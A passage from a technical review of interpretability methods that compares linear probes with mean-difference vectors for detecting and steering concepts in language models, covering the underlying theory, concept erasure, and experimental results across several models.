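With u = Σ_W^(1/2)w, the numerator becomes (uᵀΣ_W^(−1/2)Δμ)² and the denominator uᵀu. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when u points along Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ, which gives

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

The Fisher discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, separates the class means by d′ = √(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) standard deviations of the score. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Sadeghi and Becker point out that under these assumptions no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

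Logistic regression finds the same direction under the same assumptions if it has enough data. With fewer texts than dimensions, it can often separate the training texts perfectly, and with a weak penalty on the weights it then tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Σ_W also has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions, so Sadeghi and Becker use (Σ_W + rI)⁻¹Δμ with r > 0. As r grows, Σ_W matters less and the direction approaches that of Δμ.

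### An example with correlated noise

Suppose the class means differ by Δμ = (1, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it gives no information about the class. But its noise is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cancels much of that noise. The variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, while the gap between the class means stays at 1.

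| Direction | Angle from Δμ | Standard deviation of scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 0° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| (1, −0.4), with r = 1 | 22° | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| (1, −0.8), the Fisher discriminant | 39° | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The best probe describes the difference between the classes poorly. Adding its direction, (1, −0.8), to a hidden state moves the first coordinate from one class towards the other, but it also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8, even though both classes have the same average there. This changes whatever later layers compute from the second coordinate.

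The problem gets worse if the second coordinate varies little. If we divide all its values by ten, the best probe has to weight it ten times as heavily, and points along (1, −8), 83 degrees from Δμ. The probe's scores and AUROC don't change. But adding the probe direction to the hidden state now shifts the second coordinate by 8, when its standard deviation is only 0.1, which takes the hidden state far from anything the model normally produces. As with the price list and the shopping basket, the probe's weights grow when the units of a coordinate make its values smaller.

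The probe direction and the mean difference, Δμ, are also far apart in real hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker computed both for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The cosine between Δμ and the probe end of their family of directions was 0.25 to 0.46, or an angle of about 63 to 76 degrees. On held-out texts, the best probes in the family had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Directions closer to Δμ mostly worked better for steering, as the next section describes.

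### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2014 for brain recordings. A filter is the set of weights that best recovers a signal from the recorded channels, and a pattern is the direction in which the recording moves when the signal changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to neural networks. The filter comes from a single regression that predicts the label from all entries of the hidden state at once. The pattern comes from separate regressions that each predict one entry from the label, and for two classes it is the mean difference.

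To get from filter to pattern, we need the covariance Σ_h of all hidden states, regardless of class. It consists of the variation within the classes and the variation between their means:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ,

where π is the share of texts that have the concept. Multiplying by the Fisher discriminant w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_hw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)Δμ.

The bracket is a positive number, so Σ_hw points along Δμ. With classes of equal size, the example has Σ_h = [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], which maps the probe (1, −0.8) to (0.61, 0) and so removes the unwanted second entry. Statisticians call the second coordinate a suppressor variable, because it helps the prediction only by cancelling noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that for linear discriminant analysis without regularisation, the conversion completely removes the influence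 of suppressors.

The identity is exact only for the Fisher discriminant. For any other probe, Σ_hw is the covariance between the hidden state and the probe's score, so it describes how states vary with the score, not with the label. For example, if the probe is the mean difference (1, 0), the conversion gives (1.25, 0.8), which has a nonzero second entry. It is therefore better to compute Δμ directly when the labelled texts are available. The conversion is useful when only the probe and some unlabelled hidden states are available.

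*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) also cautions that the pattern depends on a probe's weights only through its scores, so two probes with different weights but the same scores have the same pattern. An entry with zero weight in the probe can still have a large value in the pattern, as the second entry did for the probe (1, 0).

Fel and colleagues also describe what the mean difference optimises. For a direction of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between its score and the label, and V the variance of the hidden states along it. The Fisher discriminant maximises R², and the mean difference maximises R²V. In the example, the mean difference predicts the label less accurately than the Fisher discriminant (R² is 0.20 rather than 0.41), but the states vary more along it (V is 1.25 rather than 0.37). Continuum regression generalises both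 by maximising R²V^g, which gives the Fisher discriminant at g = 0 and the mean difference at g = 1. As g grows further, the direction approaches the main axis of variation, which does not depend on the labels.

They tested this continuum on an image classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds, using images in which every land bird had a land background and every water bird had a water background. During training, they penalised the classifier for relying on a direction that represented the background. With the Fisher discriminant as that direction, accuracy in the worst group of test images was about 61% to 63%. It rose quickly with g and levelled off between g = 1 and g = 2. Like steering, this method needs a direction along which the state moves when the concept changes.

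### Which concepts does the mean difference include?

At the output layer, if the texts come in pairs that satisfy Definition 2.3, each pair's difference is a positive multiple of the embedding direction λ̄_W. The mean difference Δμ equals the average of these differences, so it points exactly along λ̄_W, and no inner product is needed.

Ordinary texts rarely come in such pairs. The two groups may differ in other concepts too, and Δμ includes those differences. Take the earlier directions for gender and language, γ̄_W = (1, 0) and γ̄_Z = (0.6, 0.8), with λ̄_W = (1, −0.75) and λ̄_Z = (0, 1.25). Let each context embedding be

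λ(x) = (s + e)λ̄_W + tλ̄_Z,

where s is 1 for female texts and −1 for male ones, t is 1 for French texts and −1 for English ones, and e is noise with variance 0.75. Half the texts are female. Three quarters of the female texts are French, but only one quarter of the male texts are.

The average of s rises by 2 from male to female texts, and the average of t rises by 1. The mean difference is therefore 2λ̄_W + λ̄_Z, and adding it moves language by 0.5 for each unit of gender. More data with the same imbalance wouldn't help. The mean difference isn't affected by noise that is the same in both classes, but it includes every concept whose average differs between them.

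The Fisher discriminant for these texts is a multiple of γ̄_W + 0.5γ̄_Z, which is the contaminated probe from the earlier example. This probe uses language as extra evidence because the gender score is noisy. Without the noise e, the best probe would be γ̄_W alone, since language would add nothing to a perfect gender score. The mean difference would still be 2λ̄_W + λ̄_Z, so it can include a correlated concept that a probe leaves out.

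Balancing the groups fixes this. If French makes up the same share of female and male texts, the average of t is the same in both groups and Δμ is a multiple of λ̄_W. Fel and colleagues say that the pattern recovers the concept's direction regardless of other concepts, but they assume such a balanced set, in which the concept varies independently of everything else.

Matching each text with a partner helps for the same reason, provided the partners differ in little else. Nguyen and Leng derive a formula for pairs of prompts that prevents a few pairs with large differences from dominating the average, but it can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every truthful prompt is also longer than its untruthful partner, the result will still include length.

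### When do the two conversions agree?

There are now two ways to convert a probe γ̄_W into a displacement at the output layer. The causal inner product gives Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, using the token vectors, and the filter–pattern identity gives Σ_hγ̄_W, using the context embeddings of a collection of texts. Both results transform as displacements should when the coordinates change, so that requirement doesn't favour either one. They point the same way when

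Σ_hγ̄_W = c Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W for some c > 0,

or, equivalently, when γ̄_W is an eigenvector of Cov(γ)Σ_h. This holds for every probe if Σ_h is a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹, which means that context embeddings vary most in the directions where token vectors vary least.

If the causal inner product is correct and the concepts form a basis, the two conversions agree for γ̄_W exactly when W's score is uncorrelated, across texts, with the score of every other concept in the basis. This is because the dot product of Σ_hγ̄_W with another concept's direction γ̄_Z is γ̄_ZᵀΣ_hγ̄_W, the covariance of the two concepts' scores across texts. By Lemma 2.4, the dot product of λ̄_W with every separable γ̄_Z is zero.

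Park, Choe and Veitch deliberately avoided this assumption, noting in a footnote that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text. The two conversions will then usually differ, and the gender and language texts show by how much:

| Vector added to λ(x) | Change in language per unit of gender |
|---|---|
| Trained probe, γ̄_W + 0.5γ̄_Z | 0.85 |
| Unembedding direction, γ̄_W | 0.60 |
| Mean difference, Δμ | 0.50 |
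| Σ_hγ̄_W | 0.29 |
| Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W | 0 |

The last row assumes a vocabulary in which gender and language are independent. If the vocabulary were unbalanced and the texts balanced, Σ_hγ̄_W would be the cleaner vector, because each method is affected by correlations in the data used to compute its covariance.

You could check the condition in a real model by using the unembedding table and a sample of context embeddings to measure the cosine between Σ_hγ̄ and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ for each concept. Acharya and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that hidden-state differences lean towards the axes along which token vectors vary little, which is consistent with the condition but much weaker than agreement between the two vectors. If the token vectors of LLaMA-2 vary about equally in all directions, the two conversions agree in that model only when γ̄ is close to an eigenvector of Σ_h.

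Converting several probes together removes the problem for the concepts they cover. If the columns of G are the probes, the general formula that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* takes from Haufe and colleagues is

A = Σ_hG(GᵀΣ_hG)⁻¹,

where GᵀΣ_hG is the covariance of the scores. It follows that GᵀA is the identity matrix, so each column of A changes the score of its own probe by 1 and leaves the others alone. With a full basis of d probes, Σ_h cancels and A becomes (G⁻¹)ᵀ, whose columns are the embedding directions λ̄. In the example, converting the gender and language probes together gives (1, −0.75) for gender, even though the two concepts are correlated in the texts.

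This joint conversion also works in middle layers, where Cov(γ) has no clear role, but there it guarantees only that the other probes' scores stay the same. It doesn't show how later layers will respond, and a concept without a trained probe may still change.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to remove a concept from hidden states so that no linear probe can detect it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this succeeds exactly when all classes have the same mean hidden state. Equal means are enough to prevent detection because, for a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means coincide, the probe therefore can't do better than a constant guess.

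Their method makes the means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. For two classes with overall mean μ, it reduces to

h′ = h − [wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀΔμ]Δμ,

where w is the Fisher discriminant. The formula uses the probe to estimate how much of the concept a state contains, and then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. It is the filter and the pattern in one operation.

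In the example with correlated noise and μ = 0, the state (h₁, h₂) becomes (0.8h₂, h₂). The first coordinate loses the part that depends on the class but keeps the part that h₂ predicts. The average squared change is 0.61. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the class means equal, but the average squared change would be 1.25.

Removing only the component along the probe's direction would not erase the concept. The class means would still differ by (0.39, 0.49), and a new probe would reach an AUROC of 0.63. But the old probe would give every state the same score, so someone who tested with that probe alone could conclude that the erasure had worked.

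Taking the covariance into account seems to matter in language models too. Belrose and colleagues used a method that does this to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. This raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. The older method also lacks the offset that keeps the overall mean in place, so the covariance may not explain the whole gap between the two methods.

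When the hidden states have zero mean and identity covariance, the filter and the pattern are the same. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case LEACE is the same as the simpler practice of removing a state's component along the steering vector.

*MANCE* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe can still recover a concept when the class means are equal, because the classes can have different covariances. For example, if one class varies more along some direction, values far from the mean on either side suggest that class.

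### Concept vectors in image networks

Researchers who study image networks often represent a concept by a concept activation vector, which is the weight vector of a linear classifier. They use it to test how strongly the network's output depends on the concept, or to correct that dependence. Both uses require the direction in which the state moves when the concept changes. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the classifier's weights with the pattern. When the concept is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference of the class means.

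Their experiments use nearly ideal counterfactuals, which are hard to get for language. They added or removed one concept in an image and recorded how the hidden state moved. The concepts were a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, the brightness of X-rays of hands, and body parts of artificial birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and for all three sets of images, the pattern aligned better with the true displacement than the classifier's weights did. The classifier's weights separated the classes better, as the theory predicts.

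Rescaling the features also changed how well the classifier's weights aligned with the true displacement, but it didn't affect the pattern's advantage. These results support using the mean difference to estimate how a state changes with a concept. However, they come from image networks, and Pahde and colleagues mostly inserted the concepts artificially, which gave them far more control than labelled text usually allows.

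### Encoders and decoders

Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of vector for each feature. The encoder uses the dot product of the hidden state with one vector to compute how active the feature is, and the decoder adds a multiple of the other to rebuild the state. Fel and colleagues identify the encoder vector with the filter and the decoder vector with the pattern.

The two differ for the same reason that γ̄ and λ̄ do, but with the roles reversed. If two features write along the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder vector (1, −0.75) can read the first without picking up the second, because its dot product with the second is zero.

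Real autoencoders have too many features to separate them all exactly in this way, so they rely on most features being inactive at any one time and on a threshold that sets small activations to zero. Fel and colleagues cite work on "feature absorption", in which the encoder vector bends away from features that often occur with its own, while the decoder vector does not. They recommend using the encoder vector to detect a concept and the decoder vector to specify the direction in which the concept changes the state.

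## Which steers better in experiments, a probe or the mean difference?

The mean difference usually steers better than a probe for the same concept, though the gap varies widely and sometimes disappears. The experiments behind this finding change the model's vectors before the output layer, and none uses the causal inner product to build a steering vector. They add the probe's weights unchanged, so they don't test whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ would correctly convert the probe into a steering vector.

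### Early comparisons on truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The training data were 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test with tempting false answers. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

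They then picked the heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to the output of each while the model wrote its answer. Here θ is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α sets the strength. They tried both the probe's weights and the mean difference as θ. Sadeghi and Becker cite the result as evidence that the mean difference can steer better. In Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Even when θ was the mean difference, the method used probes to choose which heads to change.

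The factor σ is larger along directions in which the outputs vary more, so the same α gives a longer push along those directions. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the push along the mean difference would be 1.8 times as long as the push along the best probe, so comparing them at the same α would favour the mean difference. Li and colleagues also measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text, which gives a fairer basis for comparison.

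Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler texts, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", with models from the LLaMA-2 family. To find which hidden states affect the answer, they replaced one state at a time with the corresponding state from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. They then measured how far the model moved from answering "FALSE" towards "TRUE". States at the end of the statement had a large effect, so they computed their directions there. The mean difference classified new sets of statements about as well as logistic regression did, and it had more influence on the model's answers.

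Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. This feature averages out of the mean difference, but logistic regression tilts its weights away from the feature's direction to keep it from affecting the score. The same tilt separates γ̄ from λ̄, since a good probe has a dot product of zero with the directions along which other concepts move the state. The explanation is consistent with the duality, although they apply it to earlier layers and don't use the unembedding table.

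Averaging removes only features that are balanced between true and false statements. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For the same statements with "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A mean difference from the plain statements alone may therefore point partly towards probable text. Marks and Tegmark also trained on both sets together, so that features with opposite correlations would largely cancel.

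### More concepts and more methods

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests both detection and steering. A language model writes some of its texts by answering instructions, either normally or with a request to work in a given concept. The request allows answers that are not fully coherent. If the answers with the concept are less coherent on average, the mean difference will also reflect that difference in coherence.

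According to Sadeghi and Becker, *AxBench* found that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect concepts equally well but have different effects as steering vectors. You therefore can't choose between them for steering based on detection scores alone. In Sadeghi and Becker's own experiments, the best probes detected truthfulness and sentiment much better than the mean difference did. Different scoring methods may explain some of this disagreement. *AxBench* scores every token in a text and keeps the highest score, whereas Sadeghi and Becker use only the last token. When they applied their last-token directions to every token and kept the highest score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10.

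The benchmark became known mainly for another result, that sparse autoencoders steer poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and name the autoencoder's features, steering with those features came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. A poor steering result can therefore come from choosing the wrong vector of a given type, including the wrong probe.

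*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares methods on multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing, and its analysis favours the mean of differences. A simple argument supports this choice. Suppose each text without the concept has a partner with it, and dᵢ is the partner's hidden state minus the text's own. We want to add one vector v to all the states without the concept to bring them as close as possible to their partners. The average squared distance to the partners is then the average of ‖dᵢ − v‖², which is smallest when v is the mean of the dᵢ.

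The answer stays the same if we measure squared distance as (dᵢ − v)ᵀM(dᵢ − v), for any positive-definite M. So the mean difference doesn't depend on the inner product, which we have to choose before we can turn a probe into a displacement.

But the mean difference can fit individual texts poorly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat on 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states were further apart along the mean difference. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with clearly different directions that steered about equally well, so a behaviour can have more than one good steering vector.

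### Comparing directions at the same side effect

A longer steering vector usually has a larger effect, so comparing two directions requires choosing a length for each. Equal length is a poor standard because length depends on the coordinates, and because some directions disturb the model far more than others of the same length.

A direction that has a larger effect at equal length can have a smaller effect at equal KL divergence. Suppose that at equal length, direction A raises the target log-odds by 1 with a KL divergence of 0.001 on unrelated text, and direction B raises them by 1.5 with a divergence of 0.004. For small pushes, the effect is proportional to the strength of the push, and the KL divergence is proportional to its square. Halving the strength of B therefore gives an effect of 0.75 at a divergence of 0.001, compared with A's effect of 1 at the same divergence.

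Sadeghi and Becker compare the effects of directions at a fixed KL divergence. For each direction w, scaled to length 1, they add a‖h‖w to the hidden state h, using six values of a. They measure the KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, then interpolate to find the direction's effect at the fixed divergence. They set that divergence by running the mean difference at one chosen strength, which gives a small value, between 0.001 and 0.003. Equal divergence on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task itself.

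### Fourteen directions between the probe and the mean difference

They compared the whole series of regularised directions, (Σ_W + rI)⁻¹Δμ, which runs from the probe at r = 0 towards the mean difference as r grows. They write the regularisation strength r as λ, which is unrelated to the context embedding λ(x). They measure it in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry of the hidden state, because hidden states have very different scales in different models. In LLaMA τ is about 0.01, and in Gemma it is several thousand.

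The main experiments used 13 values of r from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus Δμ itself, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the best false answer. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

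The second and third columns of the table list the values of r whose results were within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at r = τ, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect at r = τ | Effect at r = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
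| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

Probing worked best near r = τ, and steering always worked best closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no other direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99% to 111%). Directions between the two steered better still, by 27% to 56% on held-out reviews.

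We can reproduce much of this pattern by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the model's behaviour. At r = τ, the probe direction's cosine with Δμ is 0.25 to 0.46. The probe direction also disturbs neutral text less than Δμ does, so a push along it can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long for the same divergence. Its predicted effect is therefore 33% to 63% as large as the mean difference's. Across all 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. For sentiment, and for both concepts in Gemma, the measured effects at r = τ were larger than predicted, so the part of the push that isn't along Δμ must have helped too.

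A vector can also steer well even if it is almost useless as a probe. In Gemma, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it moved the output about as much as in the other models. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the vector's length lies along directions that don't carry the concept. These directions add noise to a probe's score, but pushing along them may do little to the output. This need not contradict Braun's finding that better separation predicts more reliable steering, because he compared behaviours within one model, and a large irrelevant component specific to Gemma would not appear in his data.

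### When the probe reads the same text that is steered

In the main experiments, the texts used to compute the directions differed from the steering prompts. For sentiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt had only the first 24 words and "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control in which they computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts.

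With the control, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was, in all six cases. But most of the good results for sentiment probes disappeared. At r = τ, the steering effect was now 22% to 54% of the mean difference's. The advantage of intermediate directions vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The control also shortened the texts, which made probing slightly worse, so it changed more than one thing.

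For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction at r = τ now steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because removing the instruction had cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. So the mean difference doesn't always steer better than the probe, even at equal side effects. The more reliable finding is that the best steering direction lies between the best probe and the mean difference, or at the mean difference itself.

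That order also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a coarser test at ten layers per model, with the original texts. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The mean difference steered truthfulness best around the middle layers and hardly at all near the end. In LLaMA, its effect fell from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28.

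The results were closer for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions. Among wrong answers that a model didn't repeat consistently when sampled several times, the mean difference turned 44% into "I don't know" in LLaMA, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, after subtracting the rate without steering. The probe's rates were 32%, 28% and 18%. This probe used r between 3τ and 32τ in at least some of the data, which already brings its direction closer to the mean difference.

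These results fit the filter–pattern identity, in which the covariance of the hidden states converts the Fisher discriminant into the mean difference. They don't test Cov(γ)⁻¹, because none of the directions were constructed using the unembedding table. Testing it would be easiest in the last layer, but the truthfulness vectors barely steer the models near that layer. Sentiment would be a better choice, since its mean difference still steers well in the late layers of all three models.

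### Moving the vectors to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also moved both kinds of vector between models. They fitted a linear map from model A's hidden states to model B's on neutral text, so that h_B ≈ Mh_A + b. A displacement δ in A then becomes Mδ in B, because the offset b cancels. For a probe w, they fitted a second map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. The score wᵀh_A is approximately wᵀNh_B plus a constant, so the probe becomes Nᵀw in B.

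In the correlated-noise example, suppose model B stores the same two coordinates as model A, but with the second divided by ten. The best probe then changes from (1, −0.8) to (1, −8) and keeps its AUROC of 0.88. If we instead convert the probe as if it were a displacement, dividing its second coordinate by ten, it becomes (1, −0.08). This probe cancels little of the noise, and its AUROC drops to 0.76.

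The same mistake was much worse in the real models. Probes moved from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma with the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, but at most 17% when moved as displacements. Gemma's mean differences had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences when moved into LLaMA and Qwen as displacements, and between −13% and 7% when moved as probes. These results strongly support the distinction between the two types of vector, but they aren't evidence for any particular inner product, because the experiment never converts one type into the other.

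Across the 12 combinations of model and concept, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, with probes doing better in 11 cases. The choice of measures may explain part of this difference, since a probe near the maximum AUROC can lose much of its separation while its AUROC drops only slightly. Measured by the separation d′, probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in 9 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones, which may have weakened the steering vectors. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

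### Turning a red rose blue

The largest failures of probe steering come from models that take both images and text. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, made vectors for six colours from artificial pictures of coloured shapes. They then tried to change the colour that each model reported for objects in 60 real photographs. For a change from colour A to colour B, they replaced every image vector h with

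h′ = h − (hᵀv_A)v_A + (hᵀv_A)v_B,

where v_A and v_B have length 1. They compared trained probes with centroids, where a colour's centroid vector is the average of its image vectors minus the overall average, and so a form of mean difference. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model reported the new colour.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
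| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| PCA-regularised probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The PCA-regularised version keeps only the part of each probe vector that lies along the main axes of the whole set. It helped in every model and beat the centroid in InternVL, so the trained probes contained a usable direction mixed with something that interfered. Probe steering doesn't always fail on this task, since the raw probe reached 61.1% in InternVL.

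Results were similar for vectors that represent combinations such as "red square". Steering counted as successful if it made the model report the new object and stop reporting the old one, without affecting a third. Raw probes succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. Centroids succeeded in 78.1% of attempts in Qwen and 75.3% in Gemma, but only 35.9% in InternVL, where regularised probes succeeded in 46.8%.

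The comparison gives the centroids two advantages. Savietto and colleagues computed them from pictures with a single object but trained the probes on scenes with several. The formula also uses v_A to measure how much of the old colour is present and to remove it, and the measured amount sets the size of the whole change. Two class means are furthest apart along the mean difference, so using a probe direction will usually give a smaller reading and a smaller change. Some of the probes' failures may therefore have come from changes that were too small. Comparing the methods at equal side effects would have ruled this out.

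The experiment didn't test a method closer to the duality, which would measure the amount of colour with a probe and then change the state along a centroid, much as LEACE does when it erases a concept. It also provides little evidence about the causal inner product, because it changes image vectors where they enter the language model, and all the model's layers lie between them and the unembedding table.

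### Steering four values separately

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, wanted a model to emphasise one value in its answers without emphasising others. They used 1,255 questions about climate and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards the future. Their probes were logistic regressions that detected whether a question involved a value. They took each mean difference between the model's states under a prompt that gave it a persona with that value and its states under a neutral prompt.

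In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the cosines between the probes and the mean differences for the same values were only 0.01 to 0.09. Pan and colleagues conclude that these cosines are no higher than those between random directions. That seems right for three of the values, but the cosine for accuracy was 0.093, and 95% of random pairs in their test had cosines below 0.031.

As with the tool-calling vectors, a low cosine is not evidence against the duality. Here the two vectors also come from different labels and prompts. A question can involve social justice without making the model argue for it, so the probe and the persona vector may represent different concepts.

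Pan and colleagues call the probes "causally inert", but their results don't fully support this. They had a language model judge whether steered answers emphasised each value more than unsteered ones, then subtracted the average rate for the other values from the rate for the target value. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, this difference was 5.8 percentage points for the probes and 5.9 for the mean differences, although the two kinds of vector were nearly orthogonal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither steered much, with differences of 0.1 points for the probes and 1.2 for the mean differences.

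Correcting the mean differences helped. These vectors overlapped heavily, probably because every persona made the model more opinionated in general. If D is the matrix with the four vectors as columns, the correction replaces D with D(DᵀD)⁻¹, which makes each new vector orthogonal to the other three original vectors. The difference between target and other values rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points, mostly because the other values received less emphasis.

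This correction resembles the dual basis, but it uses the wrong vectors. To leave another concept unchanged at the output layer, a steering vector must be perpendicular to that concept's reading direction. Pan and colleagues instead make it perpendicular to the other concept's steering direction, which treats that direction as a probe under the ordinary dot product.

The correction helps when steering vectors overlap because of an unwanted shared component, but it does harm when the vectors need that overlap to change only their own concepts. For example, the earlier writing directions for gender and language, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), each change only their own concept. They are not orthogonal, so the correction changes the gender vector to (1, 0). This is the gender probe, and steering with it moves language by 0.6 for every unit of gender.

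## Why can a direction that detects a concept fail to steer it, or steer it backwards?

A steering vector added at a middle layer must pass through the later layers, which may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. The output-layer theory omits these layers. Probe directions and mean differences don't reflect their effects either, because both are computed only from hidden states and labels.

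### How the remaining layers respond

The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each token's logit changes with each entry of a hidden state h, with one row per token and one column per entry. Adding a small vector v to h therefore changes the logits by about Jv. J depends on h, so the same vector can have different effects in different texts.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use J to work out how much a push raises the probability of a concept. They represent the concept by a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let c be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token. For a small push, the total probability of the concept's tokens changes by about

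Cov_p(c, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(c) · Corr_p(c, Jv),

where p is the model's current prediction. The covariance, standard deviations σ and correlation all weight each token by its probability. The three factors are:

- Capacity, σ_p(Jv), is how strongly the push changes the prediction at all. A push that raises every logit equally has a capacity of zero.
- Responsiveness, σ_p(c), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the concept's tokens. It is close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain, and largest when P is one half.
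- Alignment, Corr_p(c, Jv), is how well the push favours the concept's tokens over the others. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

The earlier prediction was 0.5 for "king", 0.1 for "queen" and 0.4 for "friend". If "queen" is the concept's only token, its responsiveness is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The table compares three pushes.

| Change in the logits of king, queen, friend | Capacity | Alignment | Change in P(queen) per unit of push |
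|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| 5, 5.1, 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.009 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1.43 | −0.14 | −0.060 |

The second push changes the logits a lot but barely changes the prediction. The third raises the logit of "queen" but raises the logit of "king" three times as much, so "queen" becomes less likely. If "queen" had started with a probability of 0.001, even the first push would have added only about 0.001 to that probability.

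### Four models and fifty concepts

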